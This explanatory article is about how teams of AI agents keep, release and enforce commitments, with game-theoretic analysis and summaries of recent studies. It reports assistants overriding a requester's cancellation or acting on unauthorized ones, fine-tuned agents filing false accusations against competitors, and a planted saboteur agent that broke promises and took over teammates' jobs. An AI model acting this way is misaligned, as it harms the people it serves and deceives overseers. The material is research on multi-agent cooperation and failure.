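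The cancellation came from Alice, from a colleague she had named to decide for her, from another colleague, from her manager or from a bot. Some speakers cancelled outright and others hinted. Some said that Alice no longer wanted the room, which the assistant should check with her, or that the booking was impossible, which it should verify. The researchers combined 15 such situations with two policy settings (a written rule on who may cancel, or none), two lengths of delay, eight kinds of promise and three wordings, which makes 1,440 episodes. They used the episodes from two kinds of promise for tuning, so the results come from the other 1,080.

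An assistant can drop a promise on the word of someone without standing to release it, which Wei and colleagues call unauthorized release. It can also carry out a promise that someone with standing has already released, which they call override. A test has to measure both errors, because an assistant could avoid unauthorized release by never dropping a promise, or avoid override by dropping every promise on request.

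The six models' behavior differed roughly by size. With no written policy, the small Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room anyway a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol almost never carried out the promise after Alice cancelled it. But they dropped it in 89% and 83% of runs when an ordinary colleague told them to, mostly without asking Alice.

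Forgetting accounted for some of the dropped promises. Qwen3.8-27B failed to act in 31% of runs where nobody had cancelled anything, and Llama-3.1-8B in 64%, about as often as after a message from someone without standing. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 17%, entirely because one template required an announcement without supplying its text. Forgetting can't explain how GPT-6.1 Sol responded to the colleague, though, because its response depended heavily on the wording. When the colleague only hinted that the room was unnecessary, it dropped the promise in 22% of runs, compared with 86% when the manager gave the same hint.

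In another condition, Alice cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead. Reversing Alice's release requires as much standing as cancelling does. Five of the six models acted on the colleague's word in 67% to 100% of runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%. Many didn't wait for the agenda. For a team of agents, this may be the more dangerous mistake, because a member could restart work that another had stopped for good reason.

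### A rule and a record

The written policy said that only the requester or someone the requester had named could cancel, that managers had no default right to cancel, and that the assistant should check any other cancellation with the requester. The policy largely eliminated unauthorized release in the larger models. It did little to reduce override in the small models, and GPT-6 Luna's override rate rose from 21% to 49%.

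To find out why, Wei and colleagues followed every message with a note that named the promise and the person the assistant owed it to. Unauthorized release fell in most models, but override rose in three of them, including Gemma-4-12B, where it went from 53% to 74%. The note still listed an open commitment to Alice after she had cancelled it. When the researchers added a status line that recorded the release, Gemma's override fell to 32% and GPT-6 Luna's to 3%.

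The researchers, who knew the right answer, wrote those notes. In a further test, the models kept their own ledger of promises, whom each was owed to, and its current status, and they saw the ledger after every message. Override fell to 6% or less in four of the five models tested. But without the policy, the models recorded a message from someone without standing as a release in 42% to 85% of runs, and then acted on that record.

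The table gives the percentage of episodes that each model handled correctly. If a model acted on a delegate's cancellation or on a true claim that the task was impossible, it also had to tell the creditor for the episode to count as correct.

| Model | Neither | Policy only | Ledger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 32 | 44 | 33 | 48 |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 35 | 63 | 39 | 73 |
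| **Gemma-4-12B** | 36 | 59 | 35 | 67 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 25 | 35 | 27 | 40 |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 29 | 49 | 43 | 83 |

Every model did best with both the policy and the ledger, although only GPT-6 Luna's gain over the policy alone is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had no override to correct, reached 81% with the policy and no ledger. The speakers were scripted people and workplace bots, so the rates may differ when one working agent asks another to drop a promise. Agents will probably still need both the policy and the ledger, however, because they have to know which messages can release them and keep track of what they still owe.

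For the database team, the record might look like this after B's request.

| Debtor | Creditor | Commitment | Who may release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | No format change until A reports the migration complete | A | Released by A |
| B | C | The same | C, or the lead if C has not replied in ten minutes | Open |

The entry for the lead covers the case where a teammate isn't reading its messages. C accepts this arrangement when it joins the plan, so B can ask the lead instead of relying on its own judgement. The status column also needs more than "open" and "closed". *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* lists separate end states for satisfied, released and violated commitments. The action is left undone whether a commitment was released or violated, and a teammate reading the record later has to know which happened.

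*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a team system built around such records. When one agent delegates work to another, the software creates a numbered version of the terms. A change takes effect only when both agents agree to a new version, and only someone with authority under the terms can end the commitment. The system scored up to 18.7 points higher on tasks than other ways of coordinating agents. The comparison covers the whole system, including failure recovery, so it doesn't show how much the release rules contributed. Each agent sees only the commitments it is a party to, so C would learn nothing from a record between A and B. This is a reason to give C its own entry.

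### Asking before the change

Release comes before the member acts, so the others have time to replan. If B asks first, A can finish the current batch, adapt its copying script and tell B when to make the split. C can pause its reports or explain what would break. Either can attach a condition to its permission, such as waiting until the batch ends, or refuse while refusing can still prevent harm.

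Approval after the act may settle whether B is accountable for the change, but it comes too late to prevent any damage. If the change has already crashed A's script, A and C will still have to spend the afternoon repairing the data, even if they approve the two columns.

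## What a sanction must do to keep a plan in force

Asking first takes B time, and either teammate may refuse. If B can split the column without asking and lose nothing, a selfish B has no reason to ask. A sanction gives B a reason, as long as B expects to lose at least as much from the sanction as it would gain from the change.

### How much the future has to matter

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the only sanction is to stop cooperating. Suppose B faces a partner who plays grim trigger, and so defects for the rest of the game once B has defected. If B always cooperates, it earns R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If B defects now, it earns T once and at most P in each later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

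R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

At δ = 7/8, cooperation is worth 24 points and defection 12, so the threat easily deters B from defecting. At δ = 1/8, cooperation is worth about 3.4 points and defection about 5.1, so B defects.

A milder threat requires a higher δ to deter defection. By defecting once against tit-for-tat, B gains 2 points now but loses 3 in the next round, so the threat deters B only if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. At δ = 0.6, grim trigger would deter B but tit-for-tat would not.

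*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the grim-trigger result. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. If every player prefers the same alternative outcome to an equilibrium of a game, repeated play can sustain that outcome, provided δ is high enough. But universal defection also remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, so selfish players still have to settle on cooperation even though the threat makes it possible.

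### When the breach may go unnoticed

Most teams want a sanction less drastic than ending cooperation for good. Suppose a breach gains B an amount G once, the team detects it with probability p, and the penalty is F. If B is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average result, it expects to lose pF and is deterred when

pF ≥ G.

Let G = 2, and suppose the team's log checks catch one unauthorised change in four. A penalty of 8 is then just enough, because 0.25 × 8 = 2 and B gains nothing on average. With a penalty of 6, B would gain half a point on average. If the team caught half of all breaches, a penalty of 4 would be enough.

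This assumes that the team penalises only members who break the plan. If it also penalises members who keep to the plan, with probability q, then B loses an average of qF even when it keeps to the plan, and the condition becomes (p − q)F ≥ G. With q = 0.125, the penalty needed in the example doubles to 16. If the team is as likely to penalise an innocent member as a guilty one, no penalty is large enough, because B's expected penalty is the same whether or not it breaks the plan.

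The size of F is also limited. The worst a team can usually do to an agent is remove it, and the agent loses little if the session is nearly over. Losing points matters to an agent only if its training or instructions make it pursue them. Taking away B's right to edit the database is more dependable, since it prevents a second change whether or not the loss matters to B.

### Who does the punishing

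An agent that imposes a sanction usually loses something by doing so. In the repeated game, A can hurt B only by refusing to cooperate, so A also loses the 3 points a round that the two could have been earning. In the database team, somebody has to read the logs, establish what happened and reassign B's work. Suppose whoever does this loses 3 points but prevents another breach that would have lost A and C 2 points each. Together, A and C end up 1 point better off. But if A does the work, A ends up 1 point worse off, while C ends up 2 points better off. C faces the same choice, so each may wait for the other to act.

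Tewolde and colleagues use the established term second-order free riders for players who leave the punishing to others. An agent that always cooperates is one, because it never punishes anyone. In theory the others can punish it too, if they can see enough of everyone's history to tell a player who defected for gain from one who was punishing a defector. It is simpler for the builder of a software team to assign the punishing to the lead in advance or have the harness impose the sanction automatically.

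### Penalties and prices

Unlike paying a price, paying a sanction does not entitle a member to break the plan, so the member has still committed a breach. An exit fee that the team agrees on in advance is a price, and paying it releases the member from the plan.

The team should base the size of a penalty on what B stands to gain by leaving, because it wants B not to leave at all. It should base a price on what the others stand to lose, so that B leaves only when B would gain more than they would lose.

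*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposed contracts between software agents that either party may leave at any time by paying the other a fee written into the contract. The parties set their level of commitment by choosing the fee, from no commitment at zero to a binding contract when the fee is prohibitive.

Suppose an agent has contracted to do a job that earns it 10 points, with an exit fee of 5, and a new client offers it 18. It leaves and ends up with 13 after the fee. If the old client loses 4 points from the departure, the fee more than covers the loss. If the old client loses 9, it is still 4 points worse off after receiving the fee, while the agent is only 3 better off, so the exit leaves the two of them 1 point worse off in total. Sandholm and Lesser accept that this will sometimes happen.

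The usual alternative to an exit fee is a contract that lists the events that excuse each party. Sandholm and Lesser see three problems with such lists. The parties can't foresee every event, the list becomes unmanageable once combinations of events matter, and a party that alone observes an event may lie about it. A party that pays an exit fee can leave without proving anything, whereas a member that wants to justify revising the plan needs evidence.

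Fees can keep two parties in a contract that neither wants, because each may hold on in the hope that the other will leave first and pay. Sandholm and Lesser prove that levelled commitment can still raise both parties' expected payoffs above those of a binding contract, and can make deals possible that neither would otherwise have risked. *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* uses simulations to compare ways of choosing the fees, and low fees above zero worked best in every setting.

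Exit fees make sense when another agent can take over the work and a payment makes up for the trouble. For example, B could pay a fee to drop a billing page for a more urgent job if another agent is free to write the page. A fee would not suit the database format, because nobody can estimate the damage from a mid-batch change well enough to set the fee beforehand.

### A year of tempting offers

In *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation*, Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002) studied how penalties affect a team whose members keep getting better offers. Their simulation system, SPIRE, modelled 60 agents doing computer administration for 52 weeks. The agents were simple decision-making programs, built long before language models.

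Each week a central scheduler handed out 2,000 tasks, worth between 5 and 100 each. Randomly chosen agents then received 600 outside offers, each clashing with a task the agent had already accepted. The offers were worth between 100 and 195, at least as much as the best team task. An agent that took an offer defaulted on its task. If a teammate was free, it did the task and earned the income; otherwise the task went undone. Every default also imposed a cost on the team, which was higher if no teammate was free and was split equally among all 60 members.

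The scheduler kept a score for each agent, starting at zero and updated weekly:

s(w + 1) = αs(w) − ρ₁d − ρ₂D.

Here s(w) is the score in week w, d is the number of defaults that week with a replacement, and D is the number without one. The researchers set ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 5, since a task left undone does more damage, and α = 0.5, which halves the weight of the past every week. The table shows an agent that defaults once in the first week, with no replacement, and never defaults again.

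| After week | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.5 × 0 − 5 | −5 |
| **2** | 0.5 × (−5) | −2.5 |
| **3** | 0.5 × (−2.5) | −1.25 |
| **4** | 0.5 × (−1.25) | −0.625 |

By the fourth week, the agent's score is better than that of a teammate with an otherwise clean record who has just defaulted with a replacement. If an agent defaulted like this every week, its score would fall towards −10, where each week's halving offsets the new deduction.

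Grosz and colleagues tried two ways of turning scores into penalties. Under one, the ranking policy, the agent with the best score received the ten most valuable tasks it could do, the next agent received the next ten, and so on, and the scheduler distributed the remaining tasks at random. Even a score of −0.625 put an agent behind everyone with a clean record. The size of this penalty depended on how many others had also defaulted, so agents found it hard to predict.

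Under the discount policy, the scheduler assigned all tasks at random but reduced the pay for ten of each agent's tasks. Each agent's score started at zero and rose by 1 for a default with a replacement and by 1.1 for a default without one. Under the researchers' formula, an agent with a score of 1 kept about 97% of its pay on those ten tasks, an agent at 5 kept 52%, and an agent at 10 kept 4%, before a smaller deduction for the whole team's record. An occasional default therefore cost an agent little. Another default also cost little if the agent's record was already terrible, which is a weakness of any penalty with a maximum.

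To decide whether to default, an agent estimated how much income it would lose next week and multiplied that loss by δ/(1 − δ) to account for later weeks. Suppose an offer pays 70 more than the task, and defaulting would cut next week's income by 60. The future loss counts as 40 if δ = 0.4, so the agent defaults, but as 340 if δ = 0.85, so it does the task.

When all the agents were alike, their average income was highest at δ = 0.4 with a little loyalty to the team under the ranking policy, and at δ = 0.85 with no loyalty under the discount policy. Agents that cared less about the future ran up costs for the team, and agents that cared more turned down too many good offers. Agents therefore did best when they sometimes defaulted and accepted the penalty. Under the discount policy, agents defaulted less and the team earned more from its own tasks, but individuals took home somewhat less because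 the software discarded the pay it deducted.

The results depended heavily on whether other agents were free to step in. Under the ranking policy, when outside offers rose from 30% to 75% of the number of tasks, the share of offers for which no other agent could step in rose from about 5% to 48%. Agents defaulted on a smaller share of offers, but their average income still fell.

Neither policy prevented free riding. In mixed teams, agents that gave less weight to the future earned slightly more than their more responsible teammates, although a team made up only of such agents earned less than a responsible one. They came out ahead in mixed teams because a defaulter keeps all of its outside income but pays only a sixtieth of the damage, so a default that costs the team 120 costs the defaulter 2. Grosz and colleagues had expected the penalties to prevent free riding when offers were moderately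 frequent.

They argue that charging the defaulter the whole cost would practically end defaulting but significantly cut individual incomes. They also think the free riders' advantage was too small to tempt anyone into building irresponsible agents. That seems optimistic, because even a small advantage would spread if builders copy whichever agent earns the most.

### How loyal an agent should be

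In *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, Glass and Grosz (2003) used SPIRE to study both external penalties and an internal motive they called brownie points. An agent awarded itself points for turning down an outside offer and deducted them for defaulting. A weight between 0 and 1 determined how much these points counted in its decisions relative to income.

In a team of 12 agents with a nearly full schedule, total income from team tasks and outside offers was highest at a loyalty weight of 0.3, though nearby weights did about as well. Income from team tasks alone kept rising with loyalty, but the most loyal agents reduced the group's total income by turning down outside offers worth more than the damage their absence would have done.

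This result depends on the number of tasks scheduled and on counting outside income as a benefit. With fewer tasks, total income barely changed over a wide range of weights and appeared to be highest for agents with no loyalty. If A, B and C care only about the migration, they gain nothing when a teammate earns more elsewhere, so extreme loyalty suits them better.

Glass and Grosz also measured how knowing the end date weakens a penalty. When agents knew the work would end in week 52, defaults began to climb about ten weeks earlier and ended nearly three times as high as among agents that didn't know. They advise designers not to tell agents when a collaboration will end, but this is difficult if the team works from a shared task list.

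### False accusations

SPIRE's scheduler always had accurate information about who had defaulted. But many real systems have to rely on what members report about each other, and a selfish member can use such reports to harm others.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three simulations. Marketing agents competed for votes on their posts, chatbots competed for users, and fishing companies shared a lake. All had written rules to follow, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and could report rule-breakers. In the simplest system, anyone who was reported was removed immediately and earned nothing from then on.

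Half of the agents in each simulation were bad. The researchers produced some of these by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Others had instructions to win at any cost, some of which hinted at or openly recommended misusing reports.

The fine-tuned agents broke the rules more often than good agents did. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, they also filed many false reports against competitors, though nobody had trained or told them to, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. This is close to the case where p equals q, in which the sanction gives agents no reason to follow the rules because it is equally likely whether they do or not. In the fishing simulation, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that overfishing by others reduced the reporters' own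 catch, so they benefited from reporting the real culprits.

The researchers then compared five systems. The table gives their scores against the fine-tuned agents. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random, and a higher score means it removed more rule-breakers for a given number of innocent agents removed.

| System | What happens after a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
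|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | The accused is out at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| **Checked** | A small model reviews the evidence first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| **Backfire** | As above, but the accuser is out if the model rejects the report | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| **RepVote** | A review takes place only if the accusers' combined reliability is high enough | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| **EscRepVote** | As with RepVote, but each further false report costs more reliability | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

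Checking reports helps, but with checking alone, a false accuser loses nothing and can try again in the next round. Backfire removes false accusers, but it also removes honest agents that made a mistake or whose accurate report the small model wrongly rejected. In the chatbot simulation, it did worse than chance.

EscRepVote treats accusers more gradually. An agent with v valid and f false reports has a reliability of

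(2 + v)/(3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how heavily false reports count. A new agent starts at 2/3, which is just enough to trigger a review on its word alone. With k = 3, one false report cuts its reliability to 1/3, two to 1/6 and three to about 0.1. After the first, it needs another agent to back up its accusations. Because each false report costs more than the one before, an agent can't keep its standing by mixing lies with accurate reports, as it can under RepVote.

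EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. Backfire did far better when the bad agents were explicitly instructed to abuse the reports, scoring 6.83 against 1.83 in the chatbot simulation, because it removed them as fast as they lied. A team that doesn't know what kind of misuse to expect is safer with escalation.

All these scores measure whom the systems removed, not whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better. The agents were also direct competitors who gained from each other's removal, so they had much more to gain from lying than members with a common goal do. A team whose members have separate scores, like B with its billing tests, falls somewhere between the two.

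### The cost of looking for a culprit

A team can make its sanctions more effective by watching its members more closely, since this raises p. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, measured what a team loses by watching its members. Four agents running GPT-5.4 mini worked in a simulated kitchen and talked in a shared chat. They had 180 seconds to chop, cook and serve as many soups as they could. In three-quarters of the 720 games, one agent had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time.

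The culprit did this by promising one thing and doing another, taking over its teammates' jobs, or leaving half-prepared ingredients on out-of-the-way tables. Its teammates had no sanction because they couldn't remove it and nothing they wrote could change its actions, so they had to work around it.

For each kind of misbehavior, the other agents singled out the culprit in at least 88% of games. They were worse at saying what was wrong. A message that both named the culprit and described the problem appeared in 61% of games with broken promises, 54% with job-taking and 31% with misplaced ingredients. The teams recovered clearly from broken promises and hardly at all from misplaced ingredients, where they tended to repeat the same demand without adding information. Heo and colleagues conclude that an accusation helps only when it comes with a diagnosis. But the pattern could also arise because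 broken promises are easier to notice, describe and work around.

In nearly half of the corrective messages in the games with broken promises, the speaker said it would change its own work to cover the gap. This is often the best response to a breach while work is under way, and the team can decide later whether to impose a sanction.

The researchers also ran every condition with a stronger instruction to identify who was causing a breakdown and tell that agent directly. The instruction raised output from 2.7 soups to 4.8 in teams where an agent misplaced ingredients, and from 5.0 to 6.5 where an agent took teammates' jobs. It made no significant difference where an agent broke promises. But in teams with no culprit, output fell from 8.0 soups to 5.0. The agents mistook ordinary delays for a teammate's failure, and every accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused.

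If the only danger were a teammate who misplaces ingredients, these figures suggest that the stronger instruction would gain a team 2.1 soups when it had such a member and lose it 3.0 when it didn't. The instruction would then raise average output only if more than roughly 59% of teams had such a member (3.0 divided by 5.1). Most teams should therefore start watching closely only after something goes visibly wrong in the work, such as a batch going missing.

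### Contracts and mediators

Some arrangements need no accusations because the consequences of each move follow automatically. Tewolde and colleagues compared several of these with repeated play and reputation. Six language models, instructed to maximise their own points, made more than 50,000 decisions across four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. With no arrangement in place, the newer models nearly always defected.

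A contract changes the payoffs by moving points between players according to what they do. In the database team's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points. If both players agree that anyone who defects gives the other 3 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 − 3 = 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 3 = 3 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 for defecting too. Cooperation is now better whatever the other player does. The defector can't escape the penalty, and it compensates the player who was harmed.

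A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates the choice to it, following a plan that everyone can read beforehand. The plan might be to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does, which protects a player who delegates from being exploited by one who doesn't.

In the experiment, the models wrote the contracts and mediators' plans and voted on which to use. A score of 0 in the table corresponds to everyone defecting and 1 to everyone cooperating. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

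| Arrangement | Score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, with partners' longer histories** | 0.23 | not measured |
| **Reputation, with the partner's own record** | 0.32 | not measured |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repeated play used δ = 0.8, and the models saw the last three rounds. With the payoffs in this version of the prisoner's dilemma, the grim-trigger threshold is again δ = 1/2, so the threat of retaliation should have been more than enough to sustain cooperation. It fell well short in the mixed population but worked almost perfectly after selection had favoured the models that handled it well.

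Reputation did worst, even though in theory it can sustain cooperation as well as the others. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record at all. Longer histories, which in theory allow players to punish second-order free riders, made the results worse. One reason, Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, is that a contract spells out the new incentives, while a history needs interpreting, and the players had no agreed norm for doing so. Tewolde also cautions that the experiment compared particular versions of each arrangement, and that tests against deceptive or exploitative agents are still under way.

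The contracts could rely on the game to record every move correctly, with no false reports, and a working team would lack that advantage. In the database team, someone would have to establish who split the column before anyone received a penalty. And a contract based only on the action would give B the same penalty for an accident as for a selfish change.

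## Forgiving a defection when actions go wrong by accident

Tit-for-tat has the same weakness as a contract that penalises only the action, because it responds to what B did whether or not B meant to do it. This is harmless when every move comes out as intended. If moves sometimes go wrong by accident, a single mistake can start a long exchange of punishments between two players who both want to cooperate.

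Noise takes two forms. In an error of execution, a player means to cooperate but defects, for example when B's routine tool splits the address column. In an error of perception, a player cooperates but its partner believes it defected, for example when C finds addresses missing from a report and wrongly blames B.

### One accident between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and B defects by accident in round 2.

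| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| **2** | Cooperates | Defects by accident | 0 | 5 |
| **3** | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| **4** | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| **5** | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |

In round 3, A copies B's defection while B copies A's earlier cooperation. After that they take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

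Only another accident can break the pattern. Suppose it happens in round 4, when A means to cooperate and B means to defect. If B cooperates by accident, both have cooperated, and steady cooperation resumes. If A defects by accident, both have defected, and each keeps copying the other's defection until another accident returns them to taking turns defecting.

The long-run average follows from how often the pair moves between these patterns. Let ε (epsilon) be the chance that a move comes out as its opposite, and suppose that ε is too small for two accidents to happen in one round. Steady cooperation gives way to taking turns with probability 2ε in each round, since either player can slip. Taking turns gives way to steady cooperation with probability ε and to mutual defection with probability ε. Mutual defection gives way to taking turns with probability 2ε. In the long run, entries into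 each pattern must balance exits from it. The pair therefore spends a quarter of its rounds in steady cooperation, half taking turns and a quarter in mutual defection, and each player averages

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = (R + S + T + P)/4 = 2.25.

In the long run, two tit-for-tat players who sometimes make errors earn the same average payoff as two players who toss a coin for every move, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes. This average doesn't depend on the error rate, so a lower rate only delays the decline. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically even when errors are arbitrarily rare.

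The delay can still matter. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, about 85% of eight-round games contain no accident, so a team with reliable tools and a short session could get by with strict reciprocity.

The figure of 2.25 also assumes that accidental defection is as likely as accidental cooperation. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, give a formula for the general case. If a player that means to cooperate slips ρ (rho) times as often as one that means to defect, two nearly perfect tit-for-tat players average

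(R + (S + T)ρ + Pρ²)/(1 + ρ)².

This is 2.25 with ρ = 1 but only 1.29 with ρ = 9. In a software team, accidents that break an agreement are probably more common than accidents that keep one, so strict reciprocity may do even worse than the standard figure.

### How much generosity is safe

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability g. If both players use it, B's accident draws a defection from A with probability 1 − g, which draws another from B with probability 1 − g, and so on. The expected number of further defections is

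(1 − g) + (1 − g)² + (1 − g)³ + … = (1 − g)/g.

With g = 1/10, one accident sets off nine further defections on average, and with g = 1/3 it sets off two. With g = 1 it sets off none, but B could then defect deliberately without consequence.

To find the largest safe g, suppose B is selfish and δ is close to 1, so later rounds count almost as much as the present one. A's next move depends only on B's last move, so after defecting, B can either return to cooperation or keep defecting.

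If B returns at once, it has gained T − R from the defection. In the next round, A punishes with probability 1 − g, and B then gets S instead of R. The defection doesn't pay if (1 − g)(R − S) ≥ T − R, which means

g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

If B keeps defecting, it gets T whenever A lets the last defection pass and P whenever A doesn't, an average of gT + (1 − g)P. This is no better than the R it would earn by cooperating if

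g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

A has to deter B from both, so the safe limit is the smaller of the two:

g ≤ min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = 1/3.

This is Molander's limit. (The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the same formula but mistakenly lists the answer for these payoffs as 25%.) At g = 1/3, two generous players average about 2.97 points a round if one move in a hundred goes wrong, and about 2.69 if one in eight does. Two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 in both cases.

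A has to choose at random which defections to excuse. If it excused every third one and B kept count, B could defect whenever it knew A wouldn't punish it.

When δ is smaller, the limit is lower, because B gains from a defection immediately but pays for it only if another round follows. The two conditions become

g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)) and g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(δ(T − P)).

| δ | Average number of rounds | Limit that deters a single defection | Limit that deters permanent defection |
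|---|---|---|---|
| **Near 1** | Very many | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| **7/8** | 8 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| **5/6** | 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| **2/3** | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |

Members who expect about six more handovers can safely forgive one defection in five. At δ = 2/3, the lowest value at which strict tit-for-tat deters a single defection, members cannot safely forgive any.

The limit matters only if a member might defect for gain. Members who share a goal can excuse accidents as often as they like.

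### Contrition and win-stay lose-shift

Under generous tit-for-tat, the player hurt by an accidental defection has to decide whether to end the quarrel, while contrite tit-for-tat relies on the player that caused it to accept a punishment without hitting back. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) traces contrite tit-for-tat to a 1986 book by Robert Sugden.

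The strategy gives each player a good or bad record. Boerlijst and colleagues call this record the player's standing, a different sense of the word from the power to release a commitment. A player has a good record if it cooperated in the last round, or if it defected when its own record was good and the other's was bad. Any other defection gives it a bad record. A player using the strategy defects only when its own record is good and the other's is bad.

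After B's accident in round 2, B has a bad record and A has a good one. In round 3, A defects but keeps its good record because B's was bad. B cooperates and regains its good record. In round 4, both cooperate again.

Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, needs no records. A player cooperates if both made the same move in the last round, and defects otherwise. This means the player repeats its move after earning 5 or 3 (a win) and switches after earning 1 or 0 (a loss). In round 2, A cooperated and B defected, so both defect in round 3. Their moves now match, so both cooperate in round 4.

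The next table compares how many points each player loses because of the accident, relative to steady cooperation at 3 points a round. The figures apply when no second accident happens and δ is close to 1.

| Strategy both players use | What follows B's accident | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | They take turns defecting | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| **Generous, g = 1/3** | Two further defections on average | 3 on average | 0 on average |
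| **Contrite** | A defects once | 1 | 1 |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | Both defect once | 5 | 0 |

Contrition loses the pair the fewest points, and it is the only one of the three repairs in which B shares the loss. Win-stay lose-shift repairs the damage quickly, but with these payoffs it does little to deter deliberate defection. If B defects on purpose, it gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in the next round, so it gains slightly overall whenever δ is below 1.

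Contrition fails when a player misperceives the other's move. Suppose both players cooperate in round 2, but A believes that B defected. A defects in round 3, believing this is justified, but B sees an unprovoked defection. B punishes A in round 4, which A sees as another unprovoked defection, and the two then alternate defections, as tit-for-tat players do. Generous tit-for-tat can end this cycle because one player eventually lets a defection go unpunished. Win-stay lose-shift also recovers, after one round in which only A defects and another in which both do. Boerlijst and colleagues show that different rules for keeping the record produce a strategy, Prudent Pavlov, that withstands errors in both action and perception.

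So contrition would suit the database team if B can see in its own log that its tool split the column. B could then help repair the data and accept a temporary loss of its editing rights. Contrition would not help if C had misread the log and B had done nothing.

The traces so far assume that both players move at once, but agents that hand work back and forth take turns, and this changes which rules recover from an accident. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, shows that when players take turns, win-stay lose-shift fails to recover and falls into a repeating cycle of six turns. Tit-for-tat does worse than it does with simultaneous moves, because each player answers the other's latest defection with its own and neither cooperates again. Firm But Fair, which defects only after the player has cooperated and the other has defected, recovers when players take turns. When they move simultaneously,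 they alternate in defecting. Generous tit-for-tat recovers in both settings, because every reply to a defection has the same chance of being cooperative.

### Which strategy wins depends on the other players

As Núñez Rodríguez and Neves point out, Molander compared what pairs of strategies earn against each other and did not model a population that changes over time. His limit shows how generous a player can be without inviting exploitation, but generous players may still do poorly in a given population.

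In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), Nowak and Sigmund simulated a population of 99 random strategies, each with one probability of cooperating after cooperation and another after defection, plus one strategy that was almost tit-for-tat. Strategies that earned more became more common. At first, the strategy closest to permanent defection took over. Once it had eliminated the players it could exploit, the near-tit-for-tat strategy spread. Eventually, a generous strategy with g close to 1/3 replaced everything else. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves prove a similar result for a simpler model with three strategies, in which the generous players win from some starting mixtures but not all.

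The generous players needed stricter ones to reduce the number of exploitative players first. When Nowak and Sigmund left out the near-tit-for-tat strategy, most runs ended in permanent defection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Someone building a team of agents therefore can't assume that forgiving agents will survive among exploitative ones.

In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), the same researchers let strategies take account of their own last move and introduced new strategies during the simulation, which changed the winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that 90% of these simulations reached steady cooperation, and that strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift dominated more than 90% of those. One reason is that win-stay, lose-shift exploits players who always cooperate, which keeps their numbers down and leaves defectors with fewer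 players to exploit. In Bruce Linster's simulations without random errors, the unforgiving grim trigger strategy usually made up more than half of the population.

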